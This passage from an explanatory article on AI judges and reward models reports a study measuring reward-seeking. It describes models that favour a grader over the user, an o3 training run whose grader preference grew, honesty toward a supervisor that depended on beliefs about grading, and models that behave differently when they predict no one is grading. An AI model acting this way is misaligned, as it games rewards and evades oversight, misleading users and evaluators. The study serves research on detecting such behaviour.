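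They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then leveled off. More data helped, and about 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to offset the difference. But a similar number did not close the gap between reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on the other two.

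The ratings therefore did not fully determine the reward models' values. The tests mostly used one-word answers, and the researchers did not train policies to see whether the difference carried over to ordinary conversations. An AI judge that has seen no human ratings for the task has even less to counteract its initial preferences.

### Does the policy serve the user or the grader?

A policy may exploit a reward without representing where it comes from, or it may act on beliefs about what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls the second behaviour reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asks for a random odd number, while stray text describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

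Such reasoning is not always visible, so the researchers change a model's beliefs and observe its behaviour. They fine-tune two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents state that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the user prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, they reverse the two preferences. The measure is:

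grader gap = comprehension rate when the grader prefers them − comprehension rate when the user prefers them

If the rates are 70% and 25%, the gap is 45 points in the grader's favour. A model that served the user would show a negative gap. If the documents had only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. The researchers also ran versions in which OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation conflicted with the grader.

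They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether it kept the promise depended on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or finishing at all costs.

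Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose behaviour they already knew. The gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained it to exploit rewards. The gap changed much less for a second model trained by Redwood, which exploited rewards less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

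The o3 versions were not the released product. The experiment also did not compare AI judges with human ratings, so it can't show which encourages more reward-seeking. It does show that a policy that behaves well because it predicts a grader will reward it can pass an evaluation and still behave differently when it predicts that nobody is grading.

### Choosing a judge instead of a rater pool

The strongest argument for AI judges is their low cost. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 judgments cost between $0.31 and $7.28 with the 2026 judges. If a human rater earned $15 an hour and spent a minute on each comparison, 1,000 judgments would cost $250. The AI judges were also fairly consistent, repeating 91% to 98% of their verdicts on everyday prompts. A written rubric lets outsiders see and dispute criteria that would otherwise go unstated.

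Developers who use AI raters still have to choose which model will judge. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another, so a developer that picks a judge by its general reputation may get a poor one for its task. If the developer instead picks the judge that best matches its own labels, it selects for agreement with itself, much as OpenAI did with its screening tests for InstructGPT.

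That is reasonable if the judge's job is to extend the developer's judgment, the first of the roles Coyne distinguishes. A judge can also supply evidence about facts if people check its accuracy. It is poorly suited to representing the public because it is not a sample of the population. A model can predict what the public would say, but its prediction is at best evidence of public opinion.

Some projects combine human and AI ratings. In Constitutional AI, people rated helpfulness and a model rated harmlessness. Wang and colleagues, in their work on critiques, used human explanations for part of the data. They rewarded a judge model for choosing the right response and for making the same main criticisms as a person, then trained a second model to predict that reward for the rest. They report that this worked about as well as having human explanations for all the data.

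Human ratings can also serve as a check on AI judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that several judges share. A developer could also reserve human review for comparisons on which the AI judge is unsure. Lukassen and colleagues' results partly support this approach for typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%.

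But giving the better response an emotional tone or an invented citation reversed even confident verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that ordinary AI judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's most confident errors, so a second AI opinion would rarely have caught them. People therefore need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts too. If 5% of these are wrong, checking 200 should reveal about ten errors, provided the checkers can recognise them.
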